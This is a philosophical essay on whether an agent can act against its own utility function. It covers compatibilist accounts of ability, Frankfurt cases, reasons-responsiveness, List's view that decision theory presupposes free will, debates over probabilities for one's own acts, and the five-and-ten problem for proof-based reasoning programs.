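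Anna has a global ability to choose films, since she takes the film whenever the only alternative is the ironing. Choosing the film while she ranks the concert higher would require a more local ability. Her dispositions as a utility maximiser give us no reason to think she has this local ability, because she is disposed to take whatever she ranks highest.

### Breaking a law, and acting so that a law would have been broken

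Local abilities are the target of the Consequence Argument, which starts from our lack of control over the distant past and the laws of nature. Van Inwagen considers David Lewis's reply, *Are We Free to Break the Laws?* (1981), the finest essay anyone has written in defence of compatibilism. Lewis accepts that if Anna had gone to the film in a deterministic world, either a law would have been broken or the whole past would have been different. He thinks a law would have been broken. But he distinguishes two abilities:

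- **Weak:** Anna is able to do something such that, if she did it, a law would have been broken.
- **Strong:** Anna is able to break a law. She can do something that would itself be a law-breaking event, or would cause one.

Nobody has the strong ability. Anna cannot run faster than light, for instance, because her running would itself violate a law. But going to the film violates nothing. If she had gone, a tiny event contrary to the actual laws would have happened shortly beforehand, perhaps in her brain, and everything after it would have followed in the ordinary way. Beebee, Svedberg and Whittle (2020), in *Nihil Obstat*, call this event a "divergence miracle". It would have helped to cause her trip to the cinema, whereas the trip would not have caused it. (Strictly, no law would have been broken even then, because a generalisation with an exception is not a law. Lewis means something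 that is in fact a law.)

Van Inwagen objects that Lewis credits ordinary people with the ability to perform miracles. A review of van Inwagen's book *Thinking about Free Will* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews defends Lewis, arguing that performing a miracle, in the ordinary sense, means making one happen, and Lewis agrees that nobody can do that. The reviewer expects van Inwagen to reply that the weak ability is implausible too, and answers that people have no firm intuitions about it.

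The reviewer supports this with the example of Alice, who has a button in front of her and no desire to press it. She doesn't press it, but she says that she could have, and that if she had, she would have wanted to just beforehand. If she is right, she was able to press the button, and the recent past would have been slightly different if she had, even though she has no power to change the past.

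Van Inwagen would deny that Alice could have pressed the button, just as he denies that Nightingale can let his telephone ring. The reviewer finds it more plausible that people keep an ability even when they have no desire to use it. This seems right, but it does not support the reviewer's claim that Lewis's reply is "decisive". Imagining a slightly different desire is ordinary in a way that imagining a broken law is not, so someone could accept what Alice says about herself and still doubt that Anna has the weak ability.

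In *Lewis's response to the Consequence Argument revisited*, Beebee agrees with Lewis that acting freely does not require the ability to perform miracles, but argues that his view of laws of nature prevents him from ruling out that people have this ability. She thinks Lewis could solve this problem by adopting a broadly conditional account of abilities, which would bring him closer to Hume and Moore.

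Lewis's argument also leaves open what the small miracle would have changed. It might have raised the film's utility to 11, and Anna would then have followed her new ranking, as Alice would have acted on her new desire. Or it might have left both utilities unchanged and interfered between her ranking and her choice. She would then have gone to the film against her utility function, but only because of an event she did not bring about, which looks more like a lapse than an exercise of control.

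### Lager and bitter

In 1981 Lewis did not explain what the ability to do otherwise is. He began to do so in notes dated January 2001, the year he died, which were published as *Outline of "Nihil Obstat"* (Lewis 2020). The notes open with a short argument for compatibilism. We know that we often have a choice about what to do, and we know it better than the premises of any philosophical argument against it. Nobody knows whether determinism is true. So, for all we know, people have choices in a deterministic world, and Lewis concludes that this is possible. An incompatibilist who is equally sure that people have choices can instead conclude that we have a good reason to think determinism is false.

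On Lewis's account, someone is able to do something if and only if there is no obstacle to her doing it. An obstacle is a "robust preventer", meaning something that would cause her not to do it and that would still be there if things were slightly different. Shackles and phobias are obstacles. A skilled footballer who misses a goal because of a gust of wind was still able to score, because bad luck is not an obstacle.

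Lewis then asks whether preferring not to do something is an obstacle to doing it. He can order lager although he prefers bitter. But people also say that they can't do something because they have promised not to, or because they would go to jail. Lewis answers that a preference is an obstacle when the considerations overwhelmingly favor one side, but not when they are closely balanced. He adds that people sometimes flatter themselves by pretending to be less predictable than they are, and that his own preference for bitter might be overwhelming.

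Whether Anna's preference is overwhelming depends on how much would have to change for her to prefer the film. She was able to go to the film if a friend's recommendation that morning would have been enough, but her preference was an obstacle if she would have had to lose her love of music. The gap between her utilities of 10 and 6 doesn't measure this, because the unit of a utility function is arbitrary and the gap of 4 could just as well be 400.

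Beebee and colleagues point out that a small change can also overturn an overwhelming preference. Suppose a hiring panel member strongly prefers one candidate because an administrator left that candidate's damning reference on his desk. Had he brought it to the meeting, she would have voted the other way. So the strength of a preference is a poor guide to whether it is robust in Lewis's sense.

People have more freedom on Lewis's account than on van Inwagen's, since a mild preference for bitter doesn't stop anyone from ordering lager. Lewis's account is stricter than the conditional analysis, because a person with a robust preference for bitter cannot order lager, even though she would have if she had chosen to. If Anna's preference for the concert is not robust, she can go to the film while still preferring the concert, but she has this ability because she could easily have lacked that preference.

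### Leaving a gap where the agent's desires would go

Any claim about what is possible takes some facts as given. I can't speak Finnish given my education, though my vocal cords don't prevent it. Knowles (2025) argues in *Free Will and Modal Responsibility* that incompatibilists take too much as given. They ask what Anna could have done given the whole past and all the laws of nature, a kind of possibility that philosophers call "all-in".

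Knowles proposes that we take as given only what is external to the agent's will, and leave a gap where her desires, values and aims would go. He calls the result "gap-agential" possibility. For example, the flavours on an ice-cream van settle which ones a customer could buy, and his tastes settle which of these he does buy. (Christian List, by contrast, would hold the customer's tastes fixed too and let only lower-level facts vary, such as the states of his neurons.)

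Knowles's main argument concerns excuses. If someone's surroundings forced her to do something, she can say that anyone, however virtuous, would have done the same, so her act reveals nothing bad about her. But if her own desires are among the facts that made the act unavoidable, she can say only that anyone exactly like her would have done it, which is closer to admitting fault than to excusing it.

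Knowles's view differs from the conditional analysis. Suppose a hypnotist makes a man unable to want to go for a walk. The man would still go if he wanted to, so on the conditional analysis he is able to go. Knowles can deny that he is able to, because the hypnosis is an external fact that rules out the walk.

Determinism creates a difficulty for Knowles. The state of the world long before Anna was born is external to her, but together with the laws of nature it fixes what she now desires. If we hold all of that state fixed, we also hold her desires fixed, and the gap closes. Knowles answers that we should leave out enough of the distant past to keep the gap open, for the same reason that we leave out her desires. This restriction is well motivated if he is right about excuses, but an incompatibilist may think he has explained which excuses work rather than what Anna is able to do.

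It is possible, in Knowles's sense, for Anna to go to the film, because nothing about the city, the cinema or her bank account prevents it. He leaves her utilities of 10 and 6 out of the facts he considers. Whether she could go with those utilities unchanged is a stricter question about a different kind of possibility, which Knowles thinks free will does not require.

An agent may also lack the ability to do something that is possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Anthony Kenny's example of a hopeless darts player who may hit the bull once in his life but lacks the ability to hit it. Knowles agrees that his kind of possibility may not be enough for freedom. If a chemical reaction in outer space could go either way, nothing outside Anna's will rules out either result, but she has no choice about it. So even if a stray event in her brain could send her to the film while she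 prefers the concert, this would not make her able to go against her ranking.

### Whose utility function the addict acts against

Knowles treats an addict's craving as external if it does not reflect who the addict really is. He thinks a kleptomaniac has no excuse if she says that stealing is just the way she is. He admits that he has no account of which desires are truly a person's own, and refers to Harry Frankfurt's, the best-known one.

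In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Frankfurt distinguishes first-order desires, such as wanting a drug, from second-order desires, which are desires about one's desires. A doctor who treats addicts might want to know what craving the drug feels like, and so want the craving without wanting to act on it. Someone who wants a particular desire to move him to act has what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition.

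An unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants to abstain, and he wants to act on the desire to abstain. His craving is irresistible, so he takes the drug. A willing addict has the same craving but is glad to have it, and would try to renew it if it faded. Frankfurt thinks neither addict has a free will, since each would take the drug whatever he wanted his will to be. But Frankfurt says the willing addict takes it freely and may be responsible for doing so.

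Frankfurt doesn't use utilities, but we can give each addict two rankings, one that orders his desires by strength and one that he wants to act on.

| | Take the drug | Abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of desire, both addicts | 9 | 5 |
| Ranking the unwilling addict wants to act on | 2 | 8 |
| Ranking the willing addict wants to act on | 8 | 2 |

The unwilling addict's desires can be ranked by their strength or by which he wants to act on. When he takes the drug, he follows the first ranking and goes against the second. If the second ranking is his own utility function, he acts against it. Frankfurt's theory supports this answer, because the unwilling addict identifies with his desire to abstain and regards the craving as a force that is not his own. An economist who infers utility from choice would disagree, and so would Hausman, whose total rankings would include the craving.

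The unwilling addict therefore acts against his own ranking without being able to do otherwise. His lack of freedom makes him do it, so choosing against one's utility function evidently does not prove that an agent is free.

Gary Watson objected in 1975 that second-order desires are only more desires. If a person can be alienated from his craving, he could presumably be alienated from his wish not to have it, and a third-order desire would not help, since he could be alienated from that too. Frankfurt replied that a person can commit himself decisively to one of his desires, so that no further question about higher-order desires arises. But this doesn't explain why such a commitment has an authority that other mental events lack. Watson proposed that what a person values, rather than what he wants to want, represents his point of view.

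Frankfurt later described people who cannot bring themselves to do what they have decided is best. A mother concludes after careful thought that she should give up her child for adoption. When the time comes, she cannot do it, though she has not changed her mind about the reasons. Frankfurt calls this volitional necessity. Like the addict, she cannot act otherwise, but the force that stops her comes from what she cares about most, and she does not want to be rid of it. Her judgement ranked adoption first, but if her utilities should represent what she cares about most, her judgement misrepresented her utilities.

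Anna's preference for concerts does not constrain her in this way. On Frankfurt's theory, she has a reason to regard the ranking as her own if she is content to act on it, but this does not make her able to choose the film.

### Responsibility without an alternative

Frankfurt also argued that people don't need alternatives to be responsible. His *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969) describes Black, who wants Jones to perform a certain act and would force him to if Jones seemed about to decide against it. Jones performs the act for his own reasons, and Black never has to intervene.

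Suppose that Black wants Anna to go to the concert and has secretly put a device in her brain. If she were about to rank the film above the concert, the device would raise the concert's utility to 20. The film's utility stays at 6, so the device does nothing. Anna could not have gone to the film even if her tastes had been different, because the device would have changed them back. But she went to the concert for the same reasons as on any other evening, and a device that did nothing does not seem to make her less responsible.

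Frankfurt concluded that a lack of alternatives excuses someone only if it is the sole reason she acted as she did. Black's device takes away even the ability to do otherwise if one's utilities were different, which the other compatibilists had tried to secure. Smith and Fara reply that the device would only mask Anna's ability to do otherwise, just as packing material masks the fragility of a glass. They can therefore agree that she is responsible and still hold that responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise.

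Another objection, from Robert Kane and David Widerker, is that Black has to know in advance what Anna will decide. If an earlier sign guarantees her decision, her choice is determined, and an incompatibilist will not agree that she is responsible for it. If the sign is not a guarantee, she may still be able to decide otherwise before Black can act. Defenders of Frankfurt have tried to construct cases that avoid both problems. If Anna's world is already deterministic, the example mainly shows that compatibilists can explain her responsibility by how she came to choose, without settling what else she could have done.

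### Responding to reasons

Fischer and Ravizza developed such an explanation in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). Fischer calls the resulting view semicompatibilism, which holds that responsibility is compatible with determinism even if the ability to do otherwise is not. As Cyr explains in *Is Semicompatibilism Unstable?*, they hold that a person has the control over an act that responsibility requires if the act comes from her own "moderately reasons-responsive mechanism". The mechanism is the process that leads to the act, such as ordinary deliberation.

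- **Receptivity:** across a range of possible situations with the same laws, the mechanism recognises reasons for and against the act in an understandable pattern, and some of them are moral reasons.
- **Reactivity:** in at least one such situation where there is sufficient reason to do otherwise, and the mechanism recognises it, the agent does otherwise for that reason.
- **Ownership:** the agent has taken responsibility for the mechanism. She sees that her choices affect the world, accepts that others may fairly praise or resent her for them, and bases this view of herself on appropriate evidence.

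Anna's deliberation easily passes the first two tests. If the ticket had cost $500 or a friend had needed to go to hospital, she would have recognised a reason to skip the concert and acted on it. The same process would lead to her choice in each case, but her options would be worth different amounts to her. A mechanism that always picks the option with the highest utility can therefore be fully responsive to reasons, even though it never picks an option worth 6 over one worth 10.

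Reactivity requires only one possible situation in which the agent would act on a reason to do otherwise. Alfred Mele imagined an agoraphobic man who would not leave his house even for his daughter's wedding next door, but would leave if it caught fire. Fischer and Ravizza hold that a mechanism able to react to one reason to do otherwise can react to any. This is hard to believe of the agoraphobic man, whose fear seems to prevent him from acting on any but the most extreme reasons.

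John Maier has argued that semicompatibilism is unstable. He analyses an agent's general abilities in terms of options, the acts open to her in a particular choice. He thinks that if determinism took away her options to do otherwise, it would also threaten her responsiveness to reasons. Cyr answers that "option" has more than one meaning, and that in one sense the instability is harmless and also affects Maier's own account, while in the other there is no instability.

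### Plum and the neuroscientists

Derk Pereboom has argued that conditions of this kind are not enough for responsibility. He describes four versions of a man called Plum, who kills someone called White. Turyn summarises them as follows:

1. Neuroscientists alter Plum's brain states to make him reason more selfishly than he otherwise would, and he decides to kill White.
2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum at birth so that he would often reason selfishly.
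3. Plum grew up in a community that encouraged selfish reasoning.
4. Plum is an ordinary man in a deterministic world, and the past and the laws lead him to kill White.

Pereboom designed the cases so that Plum meets the usual compatibilist conditions. Plum approves of the desire he acts on, and he would have responded to some reasons not to kill. It seems clear that the first Plum is not responsible. Pereboom finds no morally relevant difference between each case and the next, so he concludes that the ordinary Plum is not responsible either. He thinks the best explanation is that causes beyond Plum's control determined his choice in all four cases.

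In the first case, suppose sparing White was worth 10 to Plum and killing him 6, until the neuroscientists raised the 6 to 11. When Plum kills White, he follows his present utility function. If his original utilities still count as his own, he acts against them, but only because the neuroscientists changed them.

Michael McKenna replies to Pereboom by reversing the argument. He starts with an ordinary person in a deterministic world, who does not obviously lack responsibility, and argues that if the four cases are alike, Plum in the first case does not obviously lack it either. This reply is consistent, but it requires us to take seriously the possibility that a man is to blame for a murder that other people caused by adjusting his brain.

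Other compatibilists look for a difference between the cases. Fischer and Ravizza can say that the first Plum never took responsibility for the process the neuroscientists set up, so that process is not his own. Turyn argues instead that the neuroscientists mask his ability to decide on the basis of reasons. We often excuse people when something masks their abilities. A handcuffed paramedic is not to blame for failing to save a dying man, unless he handcuffed himself to avoid helping. Determinism does not mask anyone's abilities in this way, so Turyn concludes that the ordinary Plum may be responsible even though the first is not.

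A mask usually stops a disposition from showing itself, whereas Plum does deliberate and decide. Turyn answers with the example of a golfer. Wind blows the golfer's putt off course, then a jet from a sprinkler knocks the ball back towards the hole. The ball goes in, as it would have without interference, but not through the normal exercise of the golfer's skill. Similarly, Plum reaches a decision, but not through the normal exercise of his ability to reason.

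Turyn's explanation works only if there is a way Plum would have reasoned had the neuroscientists left him alone. There is such a way for the first Plum, and Turyn places the morally relevant difference between him and the second. But many people will think that the second Plum is not responsible either, and Pereboom can start his argument from his case. We also cannot say that the second Plum acts against his original utilities, because the ones the neuroscientists gave him are the only ones he has ever had.

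## Why decision theory needs options that are open

List (2024), in *Decision theory presupposes free will*, argues that decision theory makes sense only if agents have more than one possible option, so anyone who relies on the theory has a reason to believe in free will. By free will, he means that a person acts on goals, has alternative possibilities to choose from, and has causal control over what she does. His argument from decision theory mainly concerns the alternative possibilities. Compatibilists and incompatibilists start instead from free will and ask whether determinism allows it.

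### If every menu had one item

Decision theorists often draw a series of choices as a tree, in which each fork is a choice and each path is a possible course of action. The theory classifies some paths as rational and the others as irrational but still possible. If only one path continued from each fork, the theory would have no alternatives to compare.

List first considers decision theory as an account of how people ought to choose. He relies on the principle that "ought" implies "can", which means that a person ought to do something only if it is possible for her. Suppose Anna goes to the film, worth 6 to her, when the concert would have been worth 10. The theory implies that she ought to have gone to the concert. But if the film was her only possible option, the principle implies that it is false that she ought to have gone to the concert. The same reasoning applies to every choice,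 so if people can only do what they in fact do, nobody ought to do anything else, and nobody ever chooses irrationally.

A theorist could remove the concert from Anna's options, but advice about a single option is trivial. Or he could say that the theory is meant to identify which apparent option is actually possible. List thinks that this is no longer a theory of how people ought to choose. It would also be bad at its new task, since it would identify the concert as the possible option on an evening when Anna goes to the film.

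Some philosophers reject the principle. A man who has gambled away the money he owes arguably still ought to repay it. But the principle is harder to reject for advice about what to do now, because he can't act on advice to hand over money he doesn't have.

List then turns to decision theory as a way of explaining and predicting choices. Suppose an agent takes the apple from {apple, banana, coconut} and the banana from {banana, coconut}. We normally take the second choice to mean that the agent chooses the banana when a banana and a coconut are both possible. If only one option is ever possible, every real menu has one item. With three fruits there are three such menus, and the agent has to take whatever is on each, so all agents would have the same choice function, however different their tastes.

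To recover the differences, the theorist has to describe menus in some other way. List considers these:

- **Options the agent falsely believes she has.** An observer would then need to know her beliefs to know her menu. This would be a high price for economists who use revealed preference because they want to rely on behaviour alone.
- **Options the theorist falsely believes she has.** Economists sometimes study agents who are unaware of some of their options. On this reading, the unaware agent would understand her situation better than the economist, since she has fewer false beliefs about what is possible.
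- **Options someone else would take in the same situation.** Alice takes an apple, Bob a banana and Chiara a coconut, so all three fruits count as available to each of them. But we need to know what makes their situations the same. The obvious answer is that they have the same options, which makes the definition circular.

A compatibilist can instead count an option as open if the agent would get it if she chose it. If an apple and a banana are on the table, Alice would get whichever she reached for. An observer can check this without asking what she believes, and nobody has to believe anything false. A chess program compares many legal moves that are open in this sense, although its code and the position on the board determine which one it will play. *Possibility and Could-ness*, an essay on free will, similarly traces the word "could" to a planning algorithm in the brain, which labels a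 state "reachable" if there is a known path to it from the starting point.

In *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, List objects that conditional readings weaken the notion of free will. He may be right, but it doesn't follow that decision theory needs a stronger reading. Lehrer's example of the red sugar balls gives a separate reason to want one. On the conditional reading, taking a ball is an option for Lehrer because he would take one if he chose to, even though he cannot bring himself to choose one. Advising him to take one would be as useless as advising him to fly. A theorist who wants to give advice therefore has to say which choices an agent is able to make, as well as what would follow from each.

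### The man who orders no alcohol

List does not drink alcohol, and anyone who knows him well can predict that he will order a non-alcoholic drink in a bar. He says the choice is still his, because both kinds of drink are open to him. If he ordered alcohol, he would be acting against his preferences and irrationally by his own standards, but "irrational choices are not impossible".

List is replying to people who think that a predictable choice cannot be free. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, for example, uses "freedom" to mean a strong kind of physical unpredictability. List answers that unpredictability is not enough for free will, since the weather is hard to predict but makes no choices. He also denies that free will requires unpredictability. A friend who predicts List's order from his preferences implies only that nothing else would make sense for him, whereas an astronomer who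 predicts an eclipse from the laws of motion implies that nothing else can happen, given those laws.

List may well be able to order the drink, just as a vegetarian could order a steak. It is less clear that he could order it while preferring not to, since perhaps he could do so only if he came to want it. List claims that he could, because he describes the order as going against his preferences. His reason is that decision theory leaves irrational paths in the decision tree. But theorists draw these trees, and a path in one may not correspond to anything the agent can do.

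List therefore needs a further argument, and he defends open options by comparing them to gravity and the Higgs boson, just as he and Dietrich defended mental states by comparing them to electrons. If our best explanations of human behaviour require people to have alternatives, we have a provisional reason to believe that they do. The comparison is reasonable, but it justifies belief only in what the explanations require. If options in the chess program's sense would explain behaviour equally well, the success of decision theory gives us no reason to believe in anything more.

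### Possibility at the level of agents

List thinks Anna could have alternatives this evening even if the laws of physics are deterministic, because what is possible depends on the level at which we describe the world. Many arrangements of molecules have the same temperature, and in the same way many brain states could realise the same state of mind. Suppose two physical states could realise Anna's state of mind at six o'clock.

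| Physical state | Anna's state of mind | What the physical laws lead to |
|---|---|---|
| m₁ | Ranks the concert 10 and the film 6, and knows that both are available | Concert |
| m₂ | The same | Film |

Each physical state leads to a single result, so the physics is deterministic. But the state of mind in the middle column has two possible continuations. List concludes that both evenings are possible for Anna. He argues that questions about what a person can do belong to psychology and the social sciences, which describe people by their beliefs and goals, without mentioning m₁ or m₂.

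One might object that Anna is in fact in m₁, and that the film seems possible only to someone who doesn't know this. List replies that this only restates physical determinism, which he accepts. He and Marcus Pivato also describe a hypothetical world with no lowest level, where deterministic and indeterministic levels alternate without end, so no single level could settle whether events are "really" determined. The possibility of such a world doesn't show that ours is like it.

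Anna's ranking is the same in both rows of the table, so List is committed to answering yes to the strict question of whether she could choose the film with her utilities and beliefs unchanged. The formal model in *Two Intuitions about Free Will* (List and Rabinowicz, 2014) implies the same answer. In that model, the agent's state when she decides includes her utility function and her probabilities, and several actions are still possible from that state.

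List's view is easier to refute than most accounts of free will. He accepts that if our best theories of human behaviour turned out to be deterministic at the psychological level, they would refute free will as he understands it. A theory in which people's rankings of their options always fixed their choices would be deterministic in this way. His view requires decision theory to identify the rational choice without implying that the others are impossible.

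The physical level does not matter on this view, so the test also applies to machines. In *Can AI systems have free will?* (2024, preprint revised 2025), List argues that we should ask whether we have good explanatory reasons to see an AI system as an agent with goals, a choice between alternatives and control over its actions. If we do, it has free will in what he calls a pragmatic sense. He argues that we should not expect its algorithms to be indeterministic or its behaviour unpredictable.

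Critics have accused List of changing the subject. Wright (2022), in *Compatibilist Libertarianism*, grants that a system can be deterministic at one level and indeterministic at a higher one. But social scientists developed their notion of an option to explain behaviour, not to settle when people deserve blame. Someone can agree that economists should treat the film as open to Anna and still doubt that she had the kind of control that would make it fair to blame her for missing the concert. Wright thinks appealing to everyday psychology does not help, because a theory can explain why people blame each other without showing that they are right to. He also uses an example he calls the "atomic slit case" to argue that physical facts affect what we ordinarily think an agent can do.

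Wright's objection is strong against List's claim to have solved the traditional problem of free will, but weaker against the claim that decision theory needs open options. If "possible" means one thing in decision theory and another in debates about blame, an agent might be able to act against her utility function in the first sense but not in the second.

### Acting with endorsement

Even if seeing the film is possible for Anna in the relevant sense, the ability may not be worth having. If she has settled on the concert and then finds herself at the cinema because her brain was in m₂, she seems to have lost control. Kokko (2023), in *How to Amend Christian List's Theory on Free Will*, argues that a choice her reasons leave undetermined can only harm her, because if she has correctly judged the concert better, the indeterminism can only send her somewhere worse. A one-in-a-million chance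 of this would hardly matter, but only because it would almost never happen.

List and Rabinowicz answer by distinguishing what an agent can do from what she can do with endorsement. They add an "endorsement function" to their model, which takes the agent's history so far and selects some of its possible continuations. For a utility maximiser, it selects the ones with the highest expected utility. Anna's possible evenings are the concert, the film and the ironing, but she endorses only the concert. If two options tied for first place, she would endorse both. The function can also select nothing. The title character of William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice* has to decide which of her children will die, and she could endorse none of her options.

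They apply this to Martin Luther's refusal to give up his views in 1521. They think Luther could have renounced his views but could not have endorsed doing so, because it would have cost him his integrity. His refusal was free because he endorsed it and had an alternative, which he did not also need to endorse.

If free action requires endorsement, and a maximiser endorses only what ranks highest, then Anna can go to the film even though she ranks another option higher, but she cannot do so freely. She is free when she follows her utility function partly because she could act against it.

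Kokko replies with a dilemma. Given everything about Anna's psychology, including what she endorses, either it is possible that she chooses the film or it isn't. If it is possible, it is partly luck that she acts freely when she goes to the concert. On this view, Luther would have been admitting that he might have recanted and was lucky that he didn't. If it isn't possible for Anna to choose the film, a full description of her psychology leaves only one option, which is the determinism that List says would rule out free will.

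Kokko accepts the second alternative but denies that it is a threat. He proposes that the options are open when we describe them without the process that chooses between them, and that this process then settles on one because of the agent's reasons. He points out that the models List cites already work this way, since they start with a set of available options and use a rule to predict which one the agent will take. Anna's freedom would be threatened if something restricted her options regardless of her reasons, as a compulsion to steal does. On Kokko's account, the answer to the strict question is no, but this does not make Anna less free.

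List also answers the charge of luck by arguing that an agent's intention can cause her action without making the alternatives impossible. In the possible situations most like the actual one, Anna goes to the concert if she intends to and doesn't go if she lacks the intention. This explains why her going is not an accident, but not what control she would have if she went to the film instead. Rabinowicz (2024), in *Two intuitions about free will*, concedes that his and List's account of causation does not quite rule out the possibility that an undetermined action is a fluke.

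### An agent who knows what it will do

The economist Itzhak Gilboa thinks that a rational agent's options conflict with what the agent knows about itself. In *Free Will* (2008), he calls free will an illusion that rational decision-making cannot do without. In a passage that List quotes, he observes that a rational person compares the worlds that would result from each of her choices, but also learns from experience, including experience of herself. Gilboa knows, for example, that he will prefer coffee to tea and that he won't jump out of the window. He concludes that rationality requires people to treat as possible some worlds that they know to be impossible.

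List can reply that Gilboa knows only that he won't jump, not that he can't. This answers the contradiction as Gilboa states it, but a related problem remains because it depends only on what the agent is certain of.

Suppose we rank each act A by its conditional expected utility:

V(A) = Σₛ P(s | A) · u(A, s)

Here P(s | A) is the probability of state s given that the agent does A, usually defined as P(s and A) / P(A). If the agent is certain that it won't do A, then P(A) = 0, so the definition requires dividing by zero and V(A) is undefined.

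In the walker example, the probability of rain is 0.6, and the utilities are 5 for taking her umbrella, 0 for getting wet and 10 for staying dry without it. If she knows that she always takes it when rain is more likely than not, the probability that she will leave it is 0, so P(rain | leave) is 0/0. V(leave) is therefore undefined, and she cannot compare it with V(take) = 5. Yet she was certain that she would take the umbrella only because she expected V(take) to be greater than V(leave).

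The simpler formula, for acts that do not affect the states, avoids the problem because it uses the plain probability of rain. Leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 even if she is sure to take it. Causal decision theory, which ranks acts by what they can be expected to cause, extends this idea to acts that do affect the states. Evidential decision theory has the problem because it uses V, ranking acts by how good it would be to learn that one had performed them.

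A defender of V can treat conditional probability as basic instead of defining it as a ratio. The walker may have a clear view of how likely rain is if she leaves her umbrella at home, even though she is sure she will take it. Alternatively, the defender can require that a rational agent never be certain what it will do. If the probability of leaving the umbrella is 0.001 and the probability of leaving it and having rain is 0.0006, then P(rain | leave) is 0.6 and V(leave) is 4, the correct value.

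Even if an option has a tiny probability rather than none, the calculation can give the wrong answer. Suppose the walker thinks she would leave the umbrella only if a neighbour told her on the doorstep that the forecast had changed to clear skies. Then P(rain | leave) is 0 and V(leave) is 10. If she acts on this result without meeting the neighbour, she has a 60% chance of getting wet. The calculation covers only the rare days when she has a good reason to leave the umbrella, but she needed to know what would happen if she left it today.

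This suggests that "leaving the umbrella at home" describes her option too loosely. Mullen (2018) proposes that an agent's options are typically decisions that she is certain she can make. Deciding now, on her present information, to leave the umbrella is such a decision, and the neighbour's news is not part of it. The proposal also excludes actions that depend on conditions outside the agent's control, so a walker who can't be sure that her door will open has the option of deciding to go out, but perhaps not the option of going out.

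It remains unclear what makes a decision available to Anna. Some decision theorists count a decision as available if different beliefs or desires would have led to it. This test, like the conditional analysis of ability, makes the film one of Anna's options without implying that she could choose it with the utilities she has.

### Leaving one's own act out of the calculation

As a more drastic remedy, the philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi propose that a deliberating agent should assign no probabilities to the acts it is choosing between. Levi's slogan was that "deliberation crowds out prediction". One of his arguments resembles List's. An agent certain of choosing rationally will give every inferior option a probability of zero. If an option it is certain not to take is no longer a real option for it, only the best options are left, and the standard of rationality has nothing to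 exclude.

Another argument concerns bets. Decision theorists often use the price someone will pay for a bet on an event to measure how probable she thinks the event is. Suppose each dollar is worth 1 to Anna, and someone offers her a bet that pays a prize if she goes to the film. Without the bet, she goes to the concert and gets 10. If she buys the bet and goes to the film, she gets 6 plus the prize, minus the price.

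| Prize if she goes to the film | Most she would pay | Price as a share of the prize |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | $0 | 0 |
| $8 | $4 | 0.5 |
| $80 | $76 | 0.95 |

The last column should show how likely Anna thinks she is to go to the film, but it changes with the size of the prize. It reflects how much money would persuade her to go.

Spohn, in *Foundations of Decision Theory and Free Will*, now bases his case mainly on simplicity. No decision rule he knows of makes an act better or worse because the agent is more or less likely to perform it. This is true even of V. If the walker becomes twice as likely to leave her umbrella, and the proportion of rainy days among the days she leaves it stays the same, V(leave) does not change. Since the probabilities of acts don't affect how good the acts are, he thinks a model of the decision should leave them out.

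Spohn allows that people can predict their own choices. Anna can predict today what she will choose next Friday, because she can predict the situation she will be in and how she will see it. His principle covers only the acts she is now deciding between. Once she has judged the concert best, she can predict that she will go, but this prediction follows from her decision and contributes nothing to it.

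Spohn concludes from this that the acts an agent is choosing between are free from her point of view, in the sense that they have no causes. We can represent her view of the decision as a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. Spohn argues that without probabilities for those acts, no arrows lead to them. An observer's diagram of the same decision includes arrows from the agent's beliefs and desires to her act, and Spohn accepts that her act may be fully determined from the observer's point of view.

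This invites the objection that the agent's diagram is the observer's with some arrows missing, so only the observer has the whole truth. Spohn answers that an observer cannot do without the agent's point of view. Psychologists explain behaviour partly by comparing it with a rational ideal. They also need to know what that ideal should be, which is a normative question they can answer only by taking the point of view of someone deciding what to do. He may be right that both points of view are indispensable. But even though an agent can leave the causes of her act out of her deliberation, those causes may still prevent her from doing otherwise, and incompatibilists care about whether she can do otherwise.

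Several philosophers reject the ban on predicting one's own act. In his 2002 paper *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz argued that the betting argument shows less than it seems to. If a thermometer heats the bathwater, we can't use it to measure the temperature, but the water still has one. Similarly, Anna may be fairly confident that she will go to the concert even if no bet could reveal how confident she is.

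James Joyce holds that beliefs about one's own act are unusual because they can be self-fulfilling. As Anna leans towards the concert, she becomes more confident that she will go, and the decision she is forming supports her confidence. She does not need to infer it from her past behaviour. Joyce also thinks that such beliefs pose no problem for causal decision theory, since they do not affect the expected utilities of the agent's acts.

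Alan Hájek mockingly calls Spohn's principle DARC, for "deliberation annihilates rational credences" (a credence is a degree of belief). Suppose Anna is 90% sure at noon that she will go to the concert, and starts deliberating at one. On Spohn's view, her model of the decision then contains no probability for going. If she really had no opinion about going, she would also have none about whether her usual seat will be empty or whether she will be home by eleven. But people often make arrangements that depend on a choice they are still considering.

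These replies make it hard to maintain that nobody can have probabilities for her own acts while deliberating, but they do not show that an agent can be certain of its act and still deliberate. Rabinowicz, Joyce and Hájek can all allow Anna to be 90% confident about what she will do without causing the division by zero.

### Five dollars or ten

An agent that reasons by proof, instead of by probability, can get into worse trouble. Researchers who study idealised reasoning programs call one example the five-and-ten problem, and Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant describe a version of it in *Embedded Agency*. A program can take either $5 or $10, and it prefers more money. It knows its own code and the rules of the game, and it can prove theorems about both. It decides as follows:

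1. Search through all proofs up to some great length for one that taking the $5 leads to more money than taking the $10. Such a proof has to establish two claims, "if I take the $5, I get x" and "if I take the $10, I get y", where x is greater than y.
2. If the search finds such a proof, take the $5. Otherwise, take the $10.

The program might not take the $10, even though $10 is more than $5, because the word "if" in these proofs has the meaning it has in elementary logic, where "if p, then q" is true whenever p is false. If the program does not take the $10, then "if I take the $10, I get nothing" and "if I take the $10, I get a million dollars" are both true.

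Let C be the claim "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0". If the search found a proof of C, the program would take the $5, by its second rule. It would get $5, which makes the first half of C true, and it would not take the $10, which makes the second half true. So if C is provable, C is true, and the program can prove this by examining its own code. The logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 that a system of this kind that can prove "if C is provable, then C is true" can also prove C. (A version of the theorem for proofs of limited length gives the same result if the search is long enough.) The program therefore finds a proof of C and takes the $5.

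The program's reasoning contains no logical error, and every claim it proved is true. Yet it takes the option it ranks lower, because its claim about the $10 is true only because it never took the $10. The program chooses the act to which its proofs assign the larger amount, but the amounts in its proofs are not the ones it would have received.

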